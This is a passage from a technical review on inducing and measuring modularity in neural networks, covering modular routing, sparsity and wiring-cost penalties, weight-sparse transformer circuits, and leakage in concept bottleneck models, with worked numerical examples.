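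So far, the networks could form modules only by dividing up their own units. A designer can instead supply separate modules and let training decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on synthetic data with known rules. In the simplest version, the network receives two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which rule applies. The correct answer is

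y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own fixed α and β. There were between 2 and 32 rules, all equally common, and each modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Its output was a weighted sum of the modules' answers, Σ pₘyₘ, in which the weights pₘ add up to 1. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs.

| Design | What sets the weights pₘ |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one large network |
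| Modular | Each module's own confidence, computed from the inputs and the label |
| Task-informed | A learned function of the label alone |
| Oracle-routed | The label itself, so that each rule always goes to its own module |

The experiments covered about 20,000 networks of various sizes, built from plain layers, attention or recurrent units. Every training step used fresh data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the results.

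Module collapse occurs when a network underuses some of its modules. One measure is 1 − R × (share of the least-used module), where R is the number of modules. If four modules handle 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the work, the measure is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Specialisation needs a separate measure, because a network can use all its modules equally without giving any of them a role. One option is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. It is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 for none.

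| How the network uses its modules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every module does a quarter of the work on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

The oracle-routed networks usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. They also suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, and both grew worse as the number of rules increased. Choosing modules at random caused no collapse but led to less specialisation than learned routing. The task-informed networks did somewhat better than the ordinary modular ones but fell well short of the oracle-routed ones.

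The modular networks could have implemented the oracle's solution. A task-informed network is given the rule in its input, so it only has to learn to send each rule to its own module. End-to-end training, which adjusts both the modules and the routing to reduce the loss on the final answer, usually failed to produce this arrangement, even though it would have lowered the loss.

The output formula suggests one reason. The training signal that reaches module m is proportional to pₘ, so a module that starts with a small weight learns slowly, and training does little to increase its weight. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, and they suggest load balancing as a possible remedy, so better training might close some of the gap. Their result shows that having the right number of modules is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a training method that finds the right roles.

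### How exact the division has to be

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, asked what a module must be shielded from to specialise. Their data mix a regular part with an irregular part. Suppose there are eight objects, each with three two-valued properties, such as size, shape and colour, and its own identification number. A network that used only the properties could learn the regular part from three well-chosen objects, and four random ones would be enough 91 per cent of the time. The identification numbers have no such pattern, so the network has to see all eight objects to learn them.

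For linear networks trained by gradient descent from small random weights, Jarvis and colleagues proved that an undivided network never keeps the regular and irregular parts separate. Its predictions about the regular part always depend partly on the identification numbers. Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer helps but doesn't solve the problem, because both layers still receive both kinds of input. Only a network that divides inputs as well as outputs learns the regular part separately from the irregular part. If a module for the regular part has to produce even some of the irregular outputs, it behaves like the undivided network.

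They also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. It had to name each digit and identify the whole number as one of 1,000 unrelated categories. When both answers used the same layers, naming the digits generalised poorly to new images. Giving each answer its own layers brought the error on the digits close to zero on new images as well. Both answers still used the same input, so in practice a division can be useful without meeting the strict standard of the proof, although the designer had to know where to split the network.

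### Goals that change but share parts

An older line of research produced modules without a designer choosing the split. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that networks became modular when they evolved towards goals that kept changing but shared subproblems. For example, one goal might be to report whether two pairs of inputs both contain a mismatch, and the next whether at least one pair does. A network with a separate part for checking each pair can switch goals by changing only how it combines the two results. They suggested that the changing goals may guide the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the effect and helps explain why evolution can be much faster under such goals than under a fixed one.

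Changing the goals differs from the other pressures because it favors networks that can change quickly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. These experiments also used simulated evolution, which keeps the best of many varied networks, so they do not show that changing the goals would have the same effect on a single network trained by gradient descent.

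### Which conditions language models meet

Language models meet some of the conditions for separation but not others. Text contains most combinations of common features, such as French and chemistry. If the theory of Dorrell and colleagues applies to language models, this favours separate units. Rarer combinations, such as Icelandic and organic chemistry, may hardly occur, and a model that tolerates some error can ignore them. Most features are also absent from most tokens, so they can share dimensions with little interference where space is short, as in the residual stream.

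The penalties assumed in the theory match current training less well. Training usually penalises large weights but not activity, and neurons in many current models can take negative values, which is why Cammarata had to describe two poles for each one. The goals also don't change in the way that Kashtan and Alon required. Subproblems such as grammar recur across texts, but each training step typically averages over many kinds of text, so the overall goal stays much the same. Partial separation, like that found by Han and colleagues, is therefore plausible, but none of these theories predicts cleanly separated modules for each subject.

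In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) looked for the beginnings of such separation in a language model with 410 million parameters. They applied Han and colleagues' scoring method at every step of early training and compared the top 1 per cent of units for different tasks. Two closely related grammar tasks, one with regular nouns and one with irregular, already shared 15 per cent of their top units before any training, compared with a baseline of about 4 per cent for similar pairs. The shared fraction rose in two jumps to between 53 and 61 per cent by about step 80. Physical reasoning tasks, which the model had not begun to learn, shared barely more of their top units with each other than with tasks from other domains.

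Some of the overlap between related tasks therefore comes from the architecture and the wording of the prompts. The rest appeared only where the model was learning. Li and Li followed only about the first 165 training steps, too few to show whether the reasoning tasks later develop their own units.

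## Constraining connections or activity while leaving roles free

Ordinary training meets only some of the conditions under which roles separate in language models, so a designer who wants modules has to add constraints. The designer can restrict which units connect, penalize connections, or limit how many units are strongly active at once, without assigning any unit a role. These methods need no labels and little knowledge of how the task divides, but they don't guarantee separate functions.

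### Two halves with few connections between them

Béna and Goodman (2021) found that the two halves of a network took on distinct functions only when very few connections joined them. In the journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they repeated the experiment with halves of 25 units, changed the measures, and looked for other conditions that affect specialization.

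Each of the three new measures estimates how strongly one half is linked to one of the two digits:

- **Probing:** train a new classifier on one half's activations and record how accurately it names the digit.
- **Ablation:** train one readout on both halves to name the digit, blank out one half, and record the loss of accuracy.
- **Correlation:** check whether a half's activations are more alike on pairs of inputs that share the digit than on pairs in general.

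They rescale each result so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If M_mk is the link between half m and digit k, with both numbered 0 and 1, the network's specialisation is

F = ½ |(M₀₀ − M₀₁) − (M₁₀ − M₁₁)|

Suppose a probe on half 0 correctly identifies digit 0 91 per cent of the time and digit 1 only 28 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent, so the rescaled links are 0.9 and 0.2. If the figures for half 1 are 37 and 91 per cent, its links are 0.3 and 0.9, and F = ½ |0.7 − (−0.6)| = 0.65. If probes on each half identified both digits equally well, F would be 0.

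All three measures rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. At Q = 0.4, with about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remaining, the halves were only weakly specialised.

A shortage of resources also encouraged specialisation. When both halves saw both digits, whether they specialised depended mainly on their size. They divided the work once a single half was too small to recognise both digits. They did not specialise if the two digits were usually the same, since knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other.

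The halves sometimes divided the work differently from how the task suggested. In one design, each half had its own readout, and the more confident half gave the network's answer. In these networks, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding half has to recognise both digits, so F is low even though the halves have different jobs. An investigator who leaves roles free can therefore miss a real division by testing for the wrong one. When the halves shared a readout, they specialised more by digit.

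Specialisation also changed as a network processed a single input over several steps, so testing only the last step would miss these changes. The halves exchanged signals during those steps. With unchanging images and many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, which supplied new information at every step, it kept falling. If only one digit had appeared so far, both halves worked on it.

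### A penalty on weight between blocks

Instead of deleting connections, a designer can make them costly. Golechha and colleagues do this with a clusterability loss. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix W into the same number of groups, pair the groups up as modules, and compute the share of the squared weight that stays inside modules:

C = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² δᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if input i and output j belong to the same module and 0 otherwise. Take this matrix, with inputs and outputs 1 and 2 in one module and 3 and 4 in the other:

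| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The squared weights inside the modules add up to 50 + 30 = 80, and those between the modules add up to 10 + 10 = 20, so C = 80/100 = 0.8. Pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 instead would give 0.42. Because the weights are squared, a weight of 3 counts nine times as much as a weight of 1. Removing just the 3 and the −3 between the modules would raise C to 80/82, or about 0.98.

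The training loss is

L = L_CE − λ Σᵤ Cᵤ

L_CE is the ordinary prediction loss, the sum runs over the matrices that the designer wants to divide, and λ, which was 40 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the reward. The paper also writes the second term with a plus sign, as a loss to reduce, but the aim is the same. The groups can be arbitrary. Spectral clustering gave slightly better starting groups, but the advantage disappeared during training, so Golechha and colleagues use equal blocks.

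Ordinary networks score poorly. An image network trained on CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, even though spectral clustering had searched for a good division. A random split scores 0.5. The small language model Pythia-70m started with a similar score and changed quickly under the new loss.

| Clusters | Random split | Pythia-70m before | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
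| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Dividing the weights is therefore easy. Golechha and colleagues then looked for two benefits, smaller circuits and more specialised modules, and found only smaller circuits. They pruned the CIFAR-10 networks separately for each class of image, removing every connection not needed for that class. The circuits left in the ordinary network had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The connections that the loss penalises make up only a tiny share of the network, so removing them can't account for the difference, and the rest of the circuit must have changed as well.

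In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so this specialisation does not show a benefit of the loss. When the language model Gemma was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had clusters for particular kinds of question, and the clustered version performed worse.

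An earlier workshop abstract, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), was more optimistic and reported clusters that learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes. The later paper still supports the claim that the circuits are smaller. It also finds that the clusters favour different classes, but its control shows that this can happen without the special loss.

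One likely reason for the disappointing result is that the loss divides each matrix separately. Information that cannot cross between blocks in one matrix can cross in the layers before or after it or, in a transformer, through the residual stream. For example, training completely divided each component of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The model still solved the task, apparently with the same algorithm as an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues note that a module spanning several layers would need the groups in each matrix to match those in the next.

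### Charging for the length of connections

Golechha and colleagues decide before training which units share a block. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, leave that open as well. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, imitates the fact that long connections cost a brain energy, space and time. It places each unit on a plane, with one row per layer, and adds a wiring cost to the loss:

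λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|, where dᵢⱼ = A |xᵢ − xⱼ| + y

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between two units in neighbouring rows, and xᵢ and xⱼ are the units' positions along their rows, from 0 to 1. A is the width of the rows and y is the distance between them. If A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ) when one unit is directly above the other, but 1.05 when they are at opposite ends. If A = 0, position has no effect and the method becomes an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights.

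Gradient descent can shrink a heavily penalized weight, but it can't move a unit to a position where its connections are penalized less. So every 200 steps, the method takes the most strongly connected units in each layer and, for each one, makes the swap with another unit in the same layer that lowers the penalty most. A unit keeps its connections when it moves, so the swap doesn't change the network's outputs.

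If a task has independent parts, the resulting diagram can make them easy to see. One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common, and it split into two parallel parts. The method usually reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, though for one formula the error grew about tenfold from a very low starting point. All the tasks were small, and Liu and colleagues did not know whether the method would work on larger ones.

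A visibly distinct part of a network does not necessarily have its own role. In a network trained on addition modulo 59, the connections formed a tree with three branches. Removing one branch lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters whose majority corrects errors, but a majority vote of three would survive the loss of one voter whenever the other two agreed. It seems more likely that each branch supplies partial evidence, which the network adds up. Under either reading, all three branches work on the same task.

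The wiring also depends on chance. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights produced a network with its branches in mostly the same places but quite different connections near the output.

### Modules for moving along each axis

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, provides better evidence of separate functions. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to move a player around small grids. In one game, the player had to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network received the coordinates of each object relative to the player and chose which direction to step.

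Their wiring cost replaces d|w| with log(1 + d|w|), apart from a constant that adjusts the distances. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. At a distance of 1, the total is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two weights of 1 and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a single weight of 2. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 2 in both cases.

After the main training, Soligo and colleagues deleted the weakest weights and units, trained the network further without the penalty, and searched for modules. They first used the Louvain algorithm, which repeatedly moves nodes between groups to raise Q. Because this tended to split modules between layers, they then merged neighbouring groups whenever doing so improved the sum of two scores: the share of a group's weight that stays inside it, and how well the groups match those found by clustering the units' activity.

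The modules they found controlled movement along different axes. They disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50, then counted how often the player still moved along that module's axis over 10,000 games.

| Game | Penalty | Axis of the disabled module | Fall in moves along that axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, three-dimensional | Moderate | Forward and back | 83% |
| Keys | Strong | Up and down | 95% |
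| Keys | Weak | Up and down | 91% |
| Keys | Weak | Left and right | 42% |

In the obstacle games, disabling a module lowered the success rate but did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure. The remaining modules could still choose sensible steps along their own axes, as an engineer would want after removing a part. But a value of −50 is far outside the normal range, so part of the effect may be spoofing. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations instead of parameters may work better in complex networks.

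At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the average reward fell by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle game, 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, and 0.8 per cent in the key game. But the networks had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

This task suits the method unusually well because coordinates and moves are already separated by axis, so the network doesn't have to separate them before dividing its work. The label that identifies the correct key, which both axes need, fed both modules even under the strongest penalty. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single line, the same training produced only one module. The results also fit the conditions that Béna and Goodman identified, because the penalty left few connections in total and, in the obstacle games, eventually none between modules.

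### Making neurons compete

Limits on activity work differently, since they leave the wiring alone and discourage many neurons from being strongly active together. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It replaces the usual nonlinear function of an MLP layer with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The SoLU activation function multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction, which is larger when that value is large compared with those of the other neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents a feature by the values (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns the 4 into about 3.8 and leaves the others at zero. If the layer instead spreads a feature of the same overall strength over all four neurons, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each value shrinks to 0.5. SoLU therefore favors networks that give each important feature its own neuron.

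According to the summary in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), the change increased the share of MLP neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But to keep that performance, Anthropic had to add a step after SoLU that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. Rescaling can restore a weak pattern such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to full strength. Anthropic found signs that models carried other features this way, in small activations spread over many neurons. Those features may have become harder to find than before.

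By 2023 Anthropic had concluded that a sparse architecture is not enough to prevent polysemantic neurons. A calculation shows why even extreme sparsity can fail. Suppose only one neuron may be active at a time, and one spare neuron is available for two features, A and B, which are equally common and never occur together. After A the next token is always *a*, and after B it is always *b*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the loss on A is 0. On B the model has no information about the next token, and if it has to guess evenly among 1,000 tokens, the loss is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The average loss over the two features is then about 3.5. If the neuron responds to both, the model gives *a* and *b* a probability of one half each, and the loss is always log 2 ≈ 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic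 neuron, even though the two features are never active at once.

### Setting nearly all the weights to zero

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) apply the limit mainly to the weights. They train transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep falls gradually during training from 100 per cent to, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000. They also limit activations, but less strictly, keeping one in four at each point where they apply the limit. With so few connections per neuron, it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

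To test the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps as few neurons and channels as possible while still reaching a fixed loss on the task (a channel is one entry of the residual stream or of an attention head's internal signals). The mask mean-ablates everything else, and what remains is the circuit. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

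One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is small enough to describe completely. Python requires a string to close with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it, and the circuit chooses that mark. In the first layer, one neuron activates at either kind of mark, while another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

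Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. From this account, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The full sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because it tests the explanation as well as the choice of parts.

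These circuits are not modules in the full sense. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them, so those parts may also contribute to other computations. The bracket circuit uses only six channels, but these have 283 connections. Some parts keep the same meaning on ordinary code, while others respond to more than one thing. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple.

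The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of parameters, a sparser model is also less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the model interpretable. They do not expect the method to produce frontier models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model predicted.

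It is also uncertain how well the circuits represent what the whole model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of this. Drori, who trained two of the models in the follow-up below, warned in the title of a 2026 post that weight-sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

### Describing single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but not what it does elsewhere. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short programs. An example is "the current token is *import* or *from*".

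To score a description, they delete the weight everywhere except where the description applies, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and deleting the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. The inverse score measures recovery when the weight is restored only where the description does not apply. If that lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse score is 0.1. A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the last condition, a description that fits almost everything would pass.

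The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strictest test averages a weight's score over ten new samples of text and requires the average to be reliably better than an uninterpretable weight's score.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
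| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity made the describable share of nonzero weights about six times as large, and the gap between the two models was much wider on the strictest test than on the text used to write the descriptions. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

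Even a neuron with one clear function can have several parts at the level of individual weights. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, and the descriptions linked different weights to numbers with one, two or three digits. In one of Drori's models, the weights of a neuron for verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted", fell into five groups with different effects.

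Most nonzero weights have no short description that passes the strictest test, even in the sparsest model. Some descriptions probably fail because they refer to a few neighbouring tokens and cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Weights with larger effects on the loss passed more often, about one in four in the sparse models. A description that passes specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

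## Naming units in advance: concept bottlenecks and leakage

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote their descriptions after training, whereas the designer of a concept bottleneck model writes the descriptions first and then trains one unit to match each.

### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of scores ĉ = g(x), one for each concept that people have labelled in the training data. The second, f, computes the final answer from those scores alone, so ŷ = f(ĉ). Most papers test the design on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 labelled attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. f is often a single linear layer, which lets a user read off how much each attribute counts towards each species.

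The user can also intervene. If the network overlooks a red beak, the user sets that score to "present" and f recalculates the species.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the design its name, compares three ways to train the two parts. All three use a concept loss L_c, which measures how far the scores are from the human labels c, and a task loss L_y, which measures how far the final answer is from the correct answer y.

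- **Independent training:** g minimises L_c(g(x), c). Separately, f minimises L_y(f(c), y), using the true labels as its input.
- **Sequential training:** g learns in the same way and then stays fixed. After that, f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y), using the scores from g.
- **Joint training:** g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network, and as λ grows the method approaches sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that independent training has a drawback, because f learns from perfect labels but later has to work with the imperfect scores from g.

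Joint training gave the lowest error on bird species in the 2020 paper, at 19.9 per cent, compared with 24.3 for sequential and 24.0 for independent training. It may do better because it adjusts the concept scores to suit the task. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this by giving models a single concept at a time. The jointly trained model made far fewer errors than a predictor given the concept's true value, so its score must have contained information besides the concept.

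### A wing-colour score that also gives the species

Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common species using one concept, "black wings". The scores in this table are invented.

| Species | Black wings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.95 |
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.75 |
| Egret | No | 0.25 |
| Swan | No | 0.05 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the unit labels every bird correctly. The true label only narrows the species down to two, but the score identifies it exactly, and this extra information is called leakage. Even a linear f can use it, because it can separate four ranges of one score.

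Joint training rewards leakage. The concept loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averages 0.17 for these scores. Perfect scores of 1 and 0 would reduce it to zero, but f could then do no better than chance between the two species, for a task loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If f can predict the species almost perfectly from the leaky scores, leaking lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 4. A higher λ doesn't remove the incentive, because f can also distinguish a crow from a blackbird using scores of 0.999 and 0.99 if its final layer has larger weights, and the concept loss for those scores is only about 0.006.

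Leakage can also occur without any incentive. In sequential training, g might give blackbirds lower scores because their wings look brown in some light, and f could then learn that a lower but still positive score indicates a blackbird. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated this kind of leakage on synthetic data. Its sequential model reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for guessing, though the concepts themselves accounted for part of the difference.

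Leakage makes interventions unreliable. Suppose the model has correctly identified a blackbird, and a user confirms that its wings are black by setting the wing-color score to 1. If the final layer associates a score of 1 with crows, the model changes its answer to crow, even though the user's input was correct.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two kinds of leakage. Both definitions use entropy, H(a), which is the uncertainty about a in bits, and mutual information, I(a, b), the part of it that knowing b removes. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score holds about the answer:

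CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

In the example, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label for black wings supplies 1 bit and the score supplies 2, so the leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores hold about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

We can add a second unit that gives a clean yes or no for "large", which is true of the crow and the swan. The labels for wings and size are unrelated, so the second term is zero. But the wing score identifies the species and therefore the size, so the first term is 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

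Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues gave the final layer of each model the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on true concepts from the start. Each row below compares two models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy. "Soft" scores are probabilities, while "logit" scores can be any number.

| Data | Models | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Points lost on true concepts |
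|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Soft / logit, both λ = 5 | 99.3 / 99.5 | 99.0 / 99.1 | 0 / 30.1 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | Logit, λ = 5 / 0.5 | 99.3 / 99.2 | 96.5 / 96.5 | 0 / 13.9 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | Soft, λ = 0.1 / 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 67.4 |

The last model classifies every concept and every object correctly, yet it loses two-thirds of its accuracy when someone replaces its concept scores with the true values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

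Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage but never eliminated it in the jointly trained models. Removing useful concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer for a task that needed a nonlinear one increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases, the model had to use the concept scores to make up for what was missing, either the removed concepts or the nonlinear layer.

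### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the training objective is at fault. The concept loss trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. The objective therefore enforces only the first condition for a clean module, that a unit hold its assigned content.

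To measure the excess, they trained one classifier to predict an unlabelled property of the image from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the units' activations. The table shows the percentage by which the activations reduced the uncertainty about these properties, all of which were relevant to the task.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
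| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Energy-based | 25.2 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Autoregressive | 28.2 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Stochastic | 24.3 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The next three designs model how concepts depend on each other. Only the minimal model, which is the proposed remedy, consistently holds less extra information than the standard bottleneck. On CUB, the standard bottleneck holds as much extra information as an ordinary network.

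The minimal model adds a term that makes each unit predictable from its concept:

L = L_task + β Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the unit's value before the network converts it to a probability, and for a yes-or-no concept the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The crow's score of 0.95 corresponds to z = 2.94 and the blackbird's 0.75 to z = 1.10, so their penalties are 0.004 and 3.6. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, which would mask a code that used smaller differences, such as 3.0 for crows and 2.9 for blackbirds. Because the targets are fixed, a user can intervene by setting the unit to 3 or −3. In a standard model, certainty corresponds to an infinite z, so researchers instead set the unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual values.

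The penalty hardly affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent on CUB. Task accuracy fell further:

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Autoregressive | 24.2 | 29.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 | 89.9 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

The first two columns are the best evidence for the argument. In both, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties that are little help in predicting shape. The standard model still named nearly every shape correctly, so its concept units must have encoded information about shape as well. The autoregressive model's units leaked just as much, but its final layer receives only yes-or-no concepts and cannot use the leaked information.

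Standard units also kept information that was useless for the task, such as an object's orientation, and even a weak penalty removed all of it. On the real photographs in CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the extra information only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent. Concept accuracy there was about 85 per cent, and a unit's mistakes may contain information about the image. A true bottleneck is therefore possible in simple settings, but the penalty does not guarantee one.

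### Binary concepts and shuffled labels

A simpler remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. The crow and the blackbird then both get a 1, so f cannot tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. The model was still highly accurate with continuous scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent with binary ones, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

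Rounding limits a unit to one bit but does not determine what that bit means. A jointly trained model could still misuse the unit for a rarely needed concept as part of a code for the species, though this would cause some concept errors. The zero-leakage guarantee that Parisini and colleagues describe requires both binary concepts and independent training.

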